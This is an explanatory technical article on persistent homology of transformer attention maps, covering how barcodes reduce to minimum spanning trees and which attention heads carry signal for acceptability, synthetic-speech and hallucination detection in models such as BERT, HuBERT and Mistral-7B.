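# Which attention heads carry topological signal, and how they relate to known head roles

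## Attention heads, attention graphs and barcodes

A transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. It passes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given text, each head computes a table of weights showing how much every token draws on every other token. This table is a weighted graph with tokens as vertices and the weights on its edges.

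Topological data analysis is a set of methods for describing the shape of data. *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues, 2021) uses it to summarise attention graphs, then trains a simple classifier on the summaries to tell machine-written text from human writing. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same approach to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Both papers study BERT, a language model published by Google in 2018 that is tiny by present standards.

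Classifiers of this kind often do nearly as well with a handful of heads as with all of them. The chosen heads may have an identifiable role inside the model, perhaps one that other methods had already found, such as attending to the previous word. But even excellent classification doesn't show this, because a head's graph can help an outside classifier even if the model itself doesn't rely on that head. Judging whether the heads have such a role requires knowing what goes into the summaries.

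### The attention matrix

A head receives the text as a matrix $X$ with one row of numbers per token. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models and the one in most of the experiments, a row has 768 numbers. Trained matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ convert each row into three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key and divides it by $\sqrt{64}$, which gives a score $s_{ij}$. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights:

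$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad\text{or for the whole matrix}\qquad W^{\text{attn}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW^Q)(XW^K)^{T}}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

The head's output is $W^{\text{attn}}XW^V$. The new vector for token $i$ is an average of all the value vectors, weighted by row $i$ of the attention matrix, so $w_{ij}$ measures how much token $j$ contributes to the new vector for token $i$.

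Every row of the attention matrix sums to one, so a token that puts 0.9 on itself has 0.1 left for all the others together. A column can sum to more than one. If all $n$ tokens put their whole weight on the full stop, the full stop's column sums to $n$.

BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single sentence yields 144 attention matrices. BERT adds two markers to every text, a classification token at the start and a separator at the end. Most studies keep both in the graph as ordinary vertices.

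### From matrix to graph

As it stands the matrix describes a directed graph. Each pair of tokens has two weights, one for each direction, and each token has a loop for the weight it places on itself. The usual methods of persistent homology need a single number per pair, so researchers first symmetrise the matrix. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and their colleagues take the larger of the two directions and subtract it from one, so that strong attention becomes a short distance:

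$$d_{ij} = 1 - \max(w_{ij}, w_{ji}).$$

The loops drop out. What remains is a complete graph on $n$ tokens, with $n(n-1)/2$ edges whose lengths lie between 0 and 1.

Persistent homology studies the attention graph at all thresholds, which avoids having to choose one. Kushnareva and colleagues observe that a graph made by keeping only the edges with enough attention depends heavily on the threshold, and a small change can join pieces or remove loops. The construction starts with the $n$ tokens and no edges, then adds edges from shortest to longest until every pair has an edge. Each graph in this sequence contains the one before it, and the sequence is called the filtration.

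The same authors illustrate the idea with the sentence "I love you" in an early BERT head. With the two markers it has five tokens. If one ignores weights below 0.2, the graph has six edges, hangs together in one piece and contains two loops. At a higher threshold three edges remain, the loops have gone and the graph is in two pieces. Beyond the strongest weight there are five separate tokens. (Their picture runs from the dense graph to the empty one and the software they used runs the other way. The graphs are the same in reverse order, but "birth" and "death" change places, which can confuse anyone who reads the text alongside the code.)

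Using the maximum is a convention, and other choices give different graphs. Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, tried the maximum, minimum, mean and product. Suppose one token gives another an attention weight of 0.8 and gets 0.1 back. The distance between them is 0.2 with the maximum, 0.55 with the mean, 0.9 with the minimum and 0.92 with the product. For the same head, a one-sided link can therefore be among the strongest edges in one graph and among the weakest in another.

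All four choices discard direction. *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* (AlMarri, 2026), which uses the mean, gives an example with three tokens and uniform attention, so every weight is 1/3. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ to the weights that run one way round the triangle and subtracting it from those that run the other way makes attention circulate. The average of each pair is still 1/3, so every distance is still 2/3. Using the maximum would shrink the distances to $2/3 - \varepsilon$, which would show the circulation but not which way it runs, since the reversed circulation gives the same graph.

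Papers also differ in the order in which edges enter. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (2024), a study of flaws in computer code, symmetrises with the maximum but then uses attention itself as the distance. An edge enters once the threshold exceeds its weight, so the weakest edges enter first. The resulting bars describe where attention is nearly absent and are not comparable with bars from the filtration above.

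### Components, loops and bars

Betti numbers count the features of a shape. For a graph the first two matter: $\beta_0$ is the number of connected components (separate pieces) and $\beta_1$ is the number of independent loops. With $|E|$ edges and $|V|$ vertices,

$$\beta_1 = |E| - |V| + \beta_0.$$

Connecting $|V|$ vertices into $\beta_0$ components without any loops takes exactly $|V| - \beta_0$ edges. Each additional edge adds one independent loop, so a graph with $|E|$ edges has $\beta_1 = |E| - |V| + \beta_0$ independent loops. This count is called the first Betti number because the numbering starts at zero.

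These numbers change during the filtration, and persistent homology records the distance at which each feature appears, called its birth, and the distance at which it disappears, called its death. A barcode shows each feature as a bar from birth to death. All components are born at distance 0, when every token stands alone. When an edge joins two components, one of them dies and its bar ends at the length of that edge. After $n-1$ mergers, one component remains. Its bar never ends, so researchers leave it out. The other $n-1$ bars are called the H0 bars.

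Loops give the H1 bars, which depend on whether triangles are filled in. In a plain graph, a loop never goes away once it closes, so Perez and Reinauer give it a nominal death at distance 1, the end of the filtration. If each triangle is instead filled as soon as its three edges are present, a loop dies when filled triangles cover it. A single triangle then produces no bar, because it fills the moment it closes. The smallest loop that produces a bar is a ring of four tokens whose two diagonals are both weaker than its sides, and it dies when the stronger diagonal enters. Ripser++, the software used in both the 2021 and the 2022 study, fills triangles, while the formula for $\beta_1$ applies to the plain graph, so "the number of loops" may mean two different things within one paper. Perez and Reinauer also tried a directed variant, which keeps both weights of each pair and fills a triangle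 unless its edges form a directed cycle, but the computation was so slow that they ran it on only one dataset.

Filling triangles has no effect on H0, because a triangle can only fill once its corners already hang together.

For plain graphs, the barcode contains no more information than the Betti numbers at every edge length, as Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022) point out in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*. The Betti number $\beta_0$ at distance $l$ equals the number of H0 bars longer than $l$, including the infinite one, so the full series of counts determines the bars. The paper's experiments used six thresholds, which give a coarse sample of that series.

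### Why the bars are the edges of a tree

The finite H0 bars can be described more simply, without topology, using a minimum spanning tree. A spanning tree of a graph is a set of edges that connects all the vertices without a loop, and the minimum spanning tree is the one with the smallest total length. Kruskal's algorithm, published in 1956, finds it by going through the edges from shortest to longest, keeping each edge that joins two separate pieces and skipping any edge whose ends are already connected.

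Kruskal's algorithm considers edges in the same order as the filtration and keeps exactly those that merge two components. Each merger ends one H0 bar at the length of the edge, so the $n-1$ finite bars have the same lengths as the $n-1$ kept edges.

The kept edges also form the *shortest* tree. Suppose another tree lacks some kept edge $e$. Adding $e$ to that tree closes a loop. When $e$ entered the filtration, it linked a piece $C$ to something outside $C$, so the loop must also leave $C$ by some other edge $f$. That edge cannot be shorter than $e$, or it would have entered earlier and already joined $C$ to something outside. Replacing $f$ with $e$ therefore gives a tree that is no longer than before. Repeating such swaps turns the other tree into Kruskal's tree without ever increasing the total length. As AlMarri also notes, the argument does not require the triangle inequality, the rule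 that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This matters because attention weights often violate that rule.

Since a short distance is a strong weight, the minimum spanning tree of the distances is also the maximum spanning tree of attention. If $M$ is the total attention weight on that tree, then

$$\text{H0 sum} = (n-1) - M, \qquad \text{H0 mean} = 1 - \frac{M}{n-1}.$$

For texts of 128 tokens, the limit in the 2021 study, the sum is $127 - M$. The study's appendix gives $128 - M$, which is correct only if one counts the endless bar as having length 1.

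The most topological-sounding quantity in this literature is therefore the length of a minimum spanning tree, which textbook algorithms can find. Cherniavskii and colleagues report that this takes on the order of $n^2 \log n$ steps per head with Kruskal's algorithm, or $n^2$ with Prim's, and they measured 2.4 seconds for all 144 heads on a text of 512 tokens with an old graphics card. The time to compute H1 bars, which represent loops, can grow exponentially in the worst case.

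### Four tokens, worked through

An appendix to the same paper contains a toy graph with four tokens and six edges. Three edges form the spanning tree, with attention weights 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and hence distances 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The other three all have weights below 0.4. The filtration runs like this:

| Distance reached | Attention needed | Edges present | β₀ | β₁ (plain graph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
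| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

The finite H0 bars have lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so the H0 sum is 1.2 and the H0 mean is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. The formula above gives the same sum, since the tree carries 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8 units of attention and 3 − 1.8 = 1.2. With all six edges present, the first Betti number is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, one loop for each edge outside the tree. If one fills the triangles, those three loops disappear and the final first Betti number is zero.

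The three weak edges don't affect the H0 bars. Any of them could fall from 0.39 to 0.01 without changing the H0 sum (in a real head, other weights in the same row would have to rise to compensate, perhaps the token's weight on itself). The bar lengths 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 also don't show which tokens each edge joined, or whether the tree was a chain or a star. Cherniavskii and colleagues show both shapes for the sentence "There is snowing today." The tree is a chain in a first-layer head where tokens attend to the next token, and a star in a layer 9 head where they attend to the separator.

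Extreme cases with four tokens show the scale of the H0 sum. If every token attends only to itself, all distances are 1 and the sum is 3. If attention is uniform, every weight is 1/4, every bar is 3/4 long and the sum is 2.25. If each token puts its whole weight on the token before it, the sum is 0. A low sum means that a few strong links are enough to connect the text, while a high sum means that attention is diffuse or that tokens attend mostly to themselves.

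The sum also grows with the number of tokens, so a classifier may pick up sentence length rather than structure. Dividing by the number of bars removes the most obvious part of the problem, but the sum and the mean together still determine the length. As AlMarri points out, $n$ is one plus the sum divided by the mean, which in the toy graph gives 1 + 1.2 / 0.4 = 4. A linear classifier cannot compute that ratio directly, so it remains open whether a given classifier uses the length.

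### From barcodes to features

A classifier needs a fixed-length list of numbers, but the number of bars in a barcode varies with the text. Kushnareva and colleagues proposed three families of features, and most later work uses a selection of them.

Threshold counts describe the graph at a few fixed attention levels. They include $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ of the undirected graph. For the directed graph, they include the numbers of edges, simple directed cycles and strongly connected components (groups of tokens in which every token can reach every other by following the arrows). The 2021 paper uses the name "topological features" only for this family, although half of the features are ordinary graph counts.

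Barcode statistics summarise the H0 and H1 bars: the number of bars; the sum, mean and variance of their lengths; how many are born or die before or after a given threshold; when the longest bar begins and ends; and the entropy of the lengths. The entropy is $-\sum p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the length of bar $i$ divided by the total length of all bars. It is high when the bars are about equally long and low when one is much longer than the rest.

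Distances to templates measure how far the attention matrix is from an idealised pattern of zeros and ones, such as every token attending to the previous token, the next token, the separator or punctuation. They don't use homology, but papers often report one score for all three feature families together, so a good result "with topological features" may come partly from plain pattern matching.

Persistence images also put barcodes into a fixed format. Each bar is plotted as a point with its birth and death as coordinates, each point is blurred into a small weighted Gaussian hill, and the total height is added up over each cell of a grid. Perez and Reinauer feed these images to a neural network, using two per head in their simplest setting, which makes 288 per sentence.

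All these schemes compute features separately for each head and then concatenate them. With 144 heads, AlMarri's ten numbers per head give 1,440 features per sentence, while two Betti numbers at six thresholds give 1,728. Because each feature comes from a known head, one can localise the signal by training on a single head's features, dropping those of another, or comparing the weights a classifier assigns to each.

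### What changes in a decoder

BERT is an encoder, in which tokens can attend in both directions. Models that generate text, from GPT-2 to today's chat models, are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A decoder's attention matrix is therefore zero above the diagonal, and its first row is a 1 followed by zeros.

For each pair of tokens, one of the two weights is now always zero. The maximum picks the other, so the usual construction works unchanged. Using the mean instead halves every weight, so no bar can be shorter than 0.5. The minimum and the product are zero for every pair, which makes all distances equal to 1 and the barcode useless.

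Several features also become uninformative in a decoder. Each token's arrows point only to itself or to earlier tokens, so the graph has no directed cycles except self-loops, and every token is its own strongly connected component. The template for attention to the next token can never match, so the distance to it stays at its maximum.

In a decoder, H0 values also depend on token position, because later tokens spread their attention over more candidates. With four tokens and uniform attention, the second token puts 1/2 on each of its candidates, the third 1/3 and the fourth 1/4, so the H0 bars have lengths 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Their sum is about 1.92, compared with 2.25 for the same four tokens in an encoder. Raw H0 values from decoders and encoders are therefore not on the same scale, even for heads with uniform attention.

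### Barcodes inside heads and barcodes over heads

Each barcode discussed so far is computed inside one head, with tokens as the points. One can also treat each head as a point and compute a single barcode for all the heads. Papers describe both procedures as the topology of attention.

In an appendix to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, a study of how to detect fabricated answers, Mason and Anand (2026) apply persistent homology to attention matrices. For each response, they take the matrices from the last 15 layers, flatten each into a vector, and treat the vectors as a cloud of points. The filtration links heads whose matrices lie close together. Their "fragmentation" score is the total length of the H0 bars, and it averages 2.3 for common facts and 12.4 for obvious fabrications. Response length may contribute to this gap, because longer responses have larger matrices, which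 tend to lie farther apart, and they note elsewhere that fabrications run long. They say that their main claims do not depend on this analysis.

Each bar in this barcode ends when two groups of heads join, and it measures how much heads differ from one another on a text. The score adds these bars into one number for hundreds of heads. However large it is, it cannot show which heads carry a signal, because no head has its own feature to rank or remove.

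Researchers mapped attention heads by the distances between them before topological versions of the idea appeared. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared every pair of BERT heads using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and plotted the heads in two dimensions. Heads from the same layer often lay close together. Such a map can show that two heads behave alike, but finding out whether either helps predict a label requires computing something from that head's own attention matrix.

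## Testing one head at a time

The simplest way to localise topological signal is to look at one head and ignore all the others. One reduces the head's barcode to a single number, such as the H0 mean, and checks whether that number separates the classes. If it does, the head carries the signal in a modest sense: someone who saw only this head's graph could make a fair guess at the label. Other heads may do just as well, and a head that fails alone may still help in combination. (Perez and Reinauer instead rank heads with a classifier that sees all of them, which is a different test.)

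Kushnareva and colleagues give an example of such a separation in layer 9, head 7 of BERT, where the H0 sums of human-written web texts tend to be lower than those of texts from GPT-2, an early text generator. This means the head tends to put more of its attention on the spanning tree for human texts. But the paper shows histograms of these sums for only six heads, so we can't tell from them how this head compares with the 138 not shown. Comparing them all requires running the same test on every head, then confirming the best head's result on new data.

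### Choosing between two sentences

Cherniavskii and colleagues ran a test of this kind on BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar with 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 types. The types are grouped into 12 broader phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable, as with "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Random guessing would pick the acceptable sentence 50% of the time.

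The two sentences in pairs like these have the same topic and usually about the same length, so a head can't score well merely because its H0 values rise with the number of tokens.

The method trains no classifier. BERT reads both sentences, and one computes the head's H0 mean for each. Writing $\bar h(a)$ and $\bar h(b)$ for the two means, the rule is

$$\text{choose } a \text{ if } \bar h(a) < \bar h(b), \text{ otherwise choose } b.$$

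For some heads the inequality is reversed, and the acceptable sentence is the one with the higher mean. To choose the heads and the direction of the inequality for each, the researchers generated up to 100 extra pairs for each type, or at most 6,700 in all. The accuracies on BLiMP itself were as follows.

| Heads used (BERT, H0 mean) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single head (layer 8, head 0) | 75.4% |
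| Best head for each phenomenon | 81.7% |
| Ensemble of selected heads | 84.3% |
| Vote of all 144 heads | 64.8% |

So one number from one head can be used to pick the acceptable sentence three times out of four. This localisation is surprising because the H0 mean contains no information about which words the head connects.

In the second row, allowing a different head for each phenomenon adds 6.3 points, so the best head for one kind of grammatical error is often not the best for another. This method requires knowing in advance which phenomenon a pair tests, and a user with an arbitrary sentence would not know this. "The acceptability head" is a poor name for layer 8, head 0, because it has the best average over BLiMP's mixture of errors, and a different mixture could favour a different head.

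### Comparing the two graphs directly

The H0 mean summarises each sentence separately, and the two summaries are then compared. Cherniavskii and colleagues also tried Representation Topology Divergence, which compares the two sentences' attention graphs directly. It requires two weighted graphs on the same vertices, so one first matches the tokens of the two sentences one to one.

Let $A$ and $B$ be the two graphs, and let $M$ be a merged graph in which each pair of tokens gets the shorter of its distances in $A$ and $B$. As the threshold rises, $M$ joins tokens at least as early as $A$ does. A bar opens when an edge of $B$ joins two pieces in $M$ that are still separate in $A$, and it closes when $A$ joins them too. The total length of the bars measures how far $A$ lags behind $M$ in joining tokens.

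For connected components there is a short formula. At any threshold the number of open bars is $\beta_0(A) - \beta_0(M)$, and adding this up over all thresholds gives

$$\mathrm{RTD}_{\text{components}}(A,B) = \text{H0 sum}(A) - \text{H0 sum}(M).$$

In a three-token example, graph $A$ has a distance of 0.2 between tokens 1 and 2 and 0.8 between tokens 2 and 3. In $B$ these two distances are swapped, and in both graphs tokens 1 and 3 are 0.9 apart. Both graphs have H0 bars of length 0.2 and 0.8, so their barcodes are identical, with an H0 mean of 0.5. But $A$ groups token 2 with token 1, while $B$ groups it with token 3. The divergence detects this difference: the merged graph has two edges of length 0.2, so its H0 sum is 0.4 and the divergence is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

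The measure is not symmetric in general, and the rule for minimal pairs relies on this: it compares $\mathrm{RTD}(A,B)$ with $\mathrm{RTD}(B,A)$. For components, however, the term for $M$ is the same in both directions and cancels:

$$\mathrm{RTD}_{\text{components}}(A,B) - \mathrm{RTD}_{\text{components}}(B,A) = \text{H0 sum}(A) - \text{H0 sum}(B).$$

If the sentences have the same number of tokens, this is equivalent to comparing H0 means. In the three-token example, both rules give a tie. The full divergence also includes bars for loops that appear in $M$ before they appear in $A$. So if the full divergence and the H0 mean give different results on a pair of equal length, the difference must come from loops.

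With this score, an ensemble of heads from RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT with more training data, reached 88.9% accuracy on BLiMP. The human figure in the same comparison, 88.6%, is the accuracy of individual raters. The BLiMP paper reports 96.4% for its raters' majority vote, which is arguably the fairer comparison because the ensemble is also a vote of several heads.

### How much the selection contributes

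The method trains no classifier, but it chooses the heads using labels that mark which generated sentences are acceptable. How much does choosing them this way inflate the results?

Luck can't explain much of the best single head's accuracy. With 6,700 selection pairs, the accuracy of an uninformative head has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so even the luckiest of 144 such heads would score only about two points above chance. The reported accuracy also comes from BLiMP's own pairs, which weren't used to choose the head. Luck is a bigger problem when choosing a head for one phenomenon. If a phenomenon has two pair types, and so 200 selection pairs, the luckiest of 144 uninformative heads could reach about 60%. Its accuracy would fall back to 50% on the test, so luck could lead to a bad choice of head but wouldn't inflate the reported score.

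Similarity between the selection and test pairs matters more. The generated pairs cover the same 67 types as the test, and BLiMP builds its sentences from templates. The selection therefore finds heads that suit these constructions, but gives little indication of how well they would do on mistakes people make in ordinary writing.

Cherniavskii and colleagues also report the maximum over five restarts. For normally distributed results, the best of five exceeds the average by about 1.2 standard deviations. RoBERTa leads the human raters by 0.3 points, so a standard deviation of 0.26 points between restarts could produce that lead. The 20-point gap between BERT's ensemble and the vote of all its heads is far too large to come from picking the best of five restarts.

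That gap may also arise because the selection algorithm chooses both the heads and, for each head, whether a lower or higher H0 mean indicates the acceptable sentence. Suppose the acceptable sentence has the higher mean in 75% of pairs for some head. This head scores 25% under the rule "choose the lower mean" and 75% under the reverse rule. Reversing the rule is legitimate because a head that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right. But in a vote of all heads under one fixed rule, such heads would usually vote for the wrong sentence.

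The paper doesn't state whether the vote of all 144 heads had the same freedom to reverse directions. Some of that vote's scores are below 50%, which suggests that it did not, because a vote with fitted directions should rarely do worse than guessing. If so, the drop from 84.3% to 64.8% may come from added heads that are uninformative, from added heads that are informative but point the wrong way, or both. The figures therefore don't show that the signal is confined to a few heads. One could test this by fitting a direction for every head on the generated pairs and then letting all 144 vote.

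### When the feature moves the location

Kushnareva and colleagues show that the heads found to carry a signal can depend on the choice of feature. They used head-wise probing, which trains a separate classifier on each head to predict a property of the sentence. If the classifier does well, the property is readable from that head.

Their sentences come from SentEval, a collection of probing tasks. They trained a logistic regression for each head on up to 25,000 sentences and tested it on 5,000. One task was to predict the depth of a sentence's syntax tree (seven classes), and another was to predict the sentence's length (six classes). The classes are balanced, so guessing gives about 14% accuracy on depth and 17% on length.

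Each probe was run twice, once on the outputs of a frozen head (BERT's weights stay fixed) and once on the topological features of the same head. Tree depth is readable mainly in layers 1 to 5 from the frozen outputs, but mainly in layers 5 to 9 from barcode features. Sentence length is readable from most frozen heads, especially in layers 1 to 8. From topological features, it is readable in layer 1 and in a smaller number of heads in layers 2, 4, 5 and 9 to 11. On most tasks about meaning, probes on topological features do much worse than probes on frozen outputs.

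Both runs use the same BERT model and the same sentences. They differ only in the feature map, which is the function that turns a head's activity into the classifier's input.

A feature map can move the apparent location of a signal in two ways.

Topological features can discard information that is plain in a head's output. A head that always attends to the previous token with full weight has an H0 sum of zero for every sentence, so a classifier learns nothing from the lengths of its bars. But the head's output contains information about every word in the sentence, because it passes on the previous token's value vector. Such a head would score high on the frozen map and low on the topological map.

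The barcode can also expose a signal that a linear probe on the head's frozen output misses. Logistic regression can only compute a weighted sum of that output, and no weighted sum can find a maximum spanning tree. If the overall spread of attention in a middle layer varies with tree depth, the barcode may condense this existing information into a single number that is easier to read, while the linear probe finds nothing.

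The claim that tree depth is in layers 5 to 9 therefore depends on the feature map and the type of classifier as well as on BERT. Similarly, layer 8, head 0 is the best head for the H0 mean in the BLiMP experiment, but it may not be the best for anything else.

### Heads in a speech model

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022), in *Topological Data Analysis for Speech Processing*, tested single heads on recorded speech. They used HuBERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads whose tokens are short slices of audio. For each head they computed the H0 mean of the symmetrised attention graph, then ranked the heads by separation quality:

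$$SQ = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{\max(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average H0 means of the two classes and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ describe their spread. (The paper calls these variances, but the formula makes more sense with standard deviations.)

The task was to tell one synthetic voice from real speech. For every synthetic voice, several heads had a separation above 1, and for most voices some heads had a separation above 3. The best heads differed from voice to voice and were usually in the middle and upper layers. For the voice labelled A14, a threshold on a single head gave an equal error rate of 0.03%, meaning that it misclassified 0.03% of real samples and 0.03% of synthetic ones. For A19, the hardest voice, the best head's equal error rate was 36.5%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing.

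Separation quality is only a rough guide to these error rates. A19's best head has a score of 1.45, which would give an error rate of about 23% if the two distributions were bell curves of equal width. The actual rate is 36.5%, so the distributions must not fit that description. The paper also doesn't describe testing the chosen heads on separate samples, so chance may partly explain why the best of the 144 heads did well.

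Single heads separated broader labels less well. For every pair of speakers, some heads had a separation above 1, but none exceeded 3, and the best head for telling male from female speakers reached only 0.72. As with BLiMP, a single head works best when the label is narrow, and the best head changes with the label. A head that detects A14 almost perfectly is therefore not a general detector of synthetic speech.

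It is less clear what these heads respond to. In one example, the researchers coloured the H0 bars by speech sound. Slices of the same sound joined first, then different sounds joined each other, and pauses and silence joined last, with the longest bars. An H0 mean may therefore shift when a synthetic voice has more or less silence than a human one. The researchers didn't test this explanation for the heads that detect synthetic voices.

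### Detecting hallucinations with ten heads or fewer

The most developed single-head testing was done on much larger models. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) examines responses that a model bases on a supplied text, such as an answer about a passage or a summary of an article. A hallucination here is content that the text doesn't support. Their detector, TOHA, scores how firmly each response is tied to its prompt.

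The score is a modified H0 sum, computed with all distances between prompt tokens set to zero so that the prompt counts as a single piece from the start. Each remaining H0 bar represents another piece joining the rest. The total length of these bars equals that of the shortest forest that attaches every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. Dividing this length by the number of response tokens gives a value between 0 and 1.

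Suppose a response has two tokens. The first gives a weight of 0.7 to one prompt token. The second gives 0.8 to the first and at most 0.1 to any prompt token. The forest then has edges of length 0.3 and 0.2, and the score is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. If the tokens had only weak links to the prompt and to each other, the score would be close to 1.

TOHA chooses heads using a small probe set of responses labeled as hallucinated or grounded. It ranks each head by its average score on the hallucinated responses minus its average on the grounded ones. It then averages the scores of the top head, the top two, and so on up to ten, and keeps the number of heads that best separates the two groups. A higher score counts as evidence of hallucination for every head, so TOHA lacks the BLiMP selection's freedom to choose a direction for each head.

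Ten heads are less than 1% of the 1,024 in Mistral-7B. Bazarova and colleagues find that detection remains strong with only one head, and that 50 labelled examples do nearly as well as larger probe sets. For their main results, they use 100 examples to select heads and separate data for testing. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random hallucinated response gets a higher score than a random grounded one, with 0.5 for guessing.

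| Model | MS MARCO (long answers) | CNN/DM and news (summaries) | CoQA (dialogue questions) | SQuAD (reading questions) | XSum (short summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | – | – | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

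The method does well on CoQA and SQuAD and much less well elsewhere, perhaps partly because of the labels. For these two datasets, the researchers counted a response as grounded if it matched a reference answer exactly. They counted it as a hallucination only if it had little overlap with the references and GPT-4o confirmed the label. They excluded responses between these extremes, which makes the classes easier to separate. In SQuAD, the reference answers are also copied from the text, so a head that tracks copying could score well without detecting truth or falsehood more generally.

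In Mistral-7B, four heads stood out on all three datasets that the researchers compared, and in LLaMA-2-7B three did. This is better evidence of a stable location than anything in the BERT experiments. The researchers also chose heads for Mistral-7B on one dataset and tested them on another. The drops in score on XSum and CNN/DM were not statistically significant, but scores on these datasets had little room to fall. The CNN/DM score is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so even a fall to chance might go unnoticed. On the other three datasets, the researchers describe the transferred scores only as competitive.

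The stability also depends on the score. When the researchers selected heads by attention entropy or by two other measures, the best heads on MS MARCO did not carry over to CoQA. Using the ordinary spanning tree of the whole graph, with distances inside the prompt left in place, reduced the results to between 0.60 and 0.75 on CoQA and to 0.37 and 0.38 on MS MARCO. Values below 0.5 mean that hallucinated responses tended to get the lower score. The useful signal thus seems to lie in the link between response and prompt, which a barcode of the full graph mixes with the rest of the graph's structure.

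The few chosen heads are enough for a useful detector, but they don't hold all of the signal. A classifier that used the same score from every head of Mistral-7B reached 0.86 on MS MARCO and 0.98 on CoQA, compared with 0.76 and 0.89 for TOHA.

Bazarova and colleagues call the selected heads "hallucination-aware", which suggests more than the test can establish. One clue to what the heads do is that many are among the model's 25 strongest copying heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and attend to what followed it. For LLaMA-2-7B, averaging the scores of the top four copying heads, without using hallucination labels, gave 0.89 on CoQA and 0.62 on MS MARCO, almost as good as the heads TOHA selects. For Mistral-7B it gave 0.77 and 0.66, which is 0.12 and 0.10 lower than TOHA's selection. Copying therefore accounts for much of the signal in LLaMA-2-7B and less of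 it in Mistral-7B. The paper does not ablate these heads, so it does not show whether either model needs them to stay faithful to a text.

### Per-head tests in 2026

More recent work has moved away from H0 bars. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) compares hallucinated and correct answers head by head in four models, using questions without a supplied text. It uses four features, none of them barcodes, although its subtitle includes the word "topological". Forman–Ricci curvature is low when information between two tokens has to pass through a bottleneck, and "outgoingness" is the total attention that two tokens give to others. The other two features are the entropy of attention and the weight that tokens put on themselves.

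The heads that differ for hallucinated answers, and the direction of the difference, vary by model, so results from one model are a poor guide to another. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, most of the heads examined in the last five layers have lower curvature for hallucinated answers, and the differences in outgoingness and entropy are also the clearest of the four models. Mistral 7B shows a similar but weaker pattern. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, curvature drops only in the last layer, in most of its heads. Self-attention is higher for hallucinated answers in most heads of these two models, but tends to be lower in LLaMA and Mistral.

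These results also look less concentrated than TOHA's, but the two tests measure different things. Jalilifard and colleagues use the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. With thousands of answers, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to help classify any single answer. An uncorrected 5% threshold would also flag about 51 of LLaMA 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads, and about 205 of Qwen3-32B's 4,096, even if none carried any signal. A map of significant heads will therefore usually show more heads than a map of those that separate the classes well.

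*HalluZig* (2026) returns to persistent homology but follows how attention changes within the model. It uses zigzag persistence, in which edges can disappear as well as appear along the sequence of graphs. The paper reports that its detector generalises well across models but requires a lot of computation for long texts. If the signal lies in the change from one stage to the next, no single head's barcode would contain it, so the detector's success does not help locate the signal in particular heads. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the BLiMP experiment on a language model from 2025 or 2026, and it remains unknown whether one head's H0 mean can still pick out the acceptable sentence in such a model.

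## Ranking heads inside a classifier that sees them all

When a single classifier receives the features of all the heads together, localisation instead means measuring how much the classifier's output or accuracy depends on each head, given everything the other heads supply. Training the classifier doesn't rank the heads by itself, so a further procedure is needed to divide credit for the result among them. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps*, for example, reports accuracies for features pooled from all heads but doesn't rank the heads.

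A head's share can differ greatly from its performance alone. Suppose the H0 sum of head 1 is $y + \ell$, where $y$ is 1 for acceptable sentences and −1 for unacceptable ones, and $\ell$ depends only on sentence length. The H0 sum of head 2 is $\ell$. If length is unrelated to acceptability, head 2 fails every single-head test. But subtracting its sum from head 1's leaves $y$, so a linear classifier given both sums makes no mistakes, which it could not do without head 2. Now add head 3, an exact copy of head 1. The classifier can use either copy or a mixture of the two, and all of these options fit the data equally well, so the split of weight between the copies depends on the training method.

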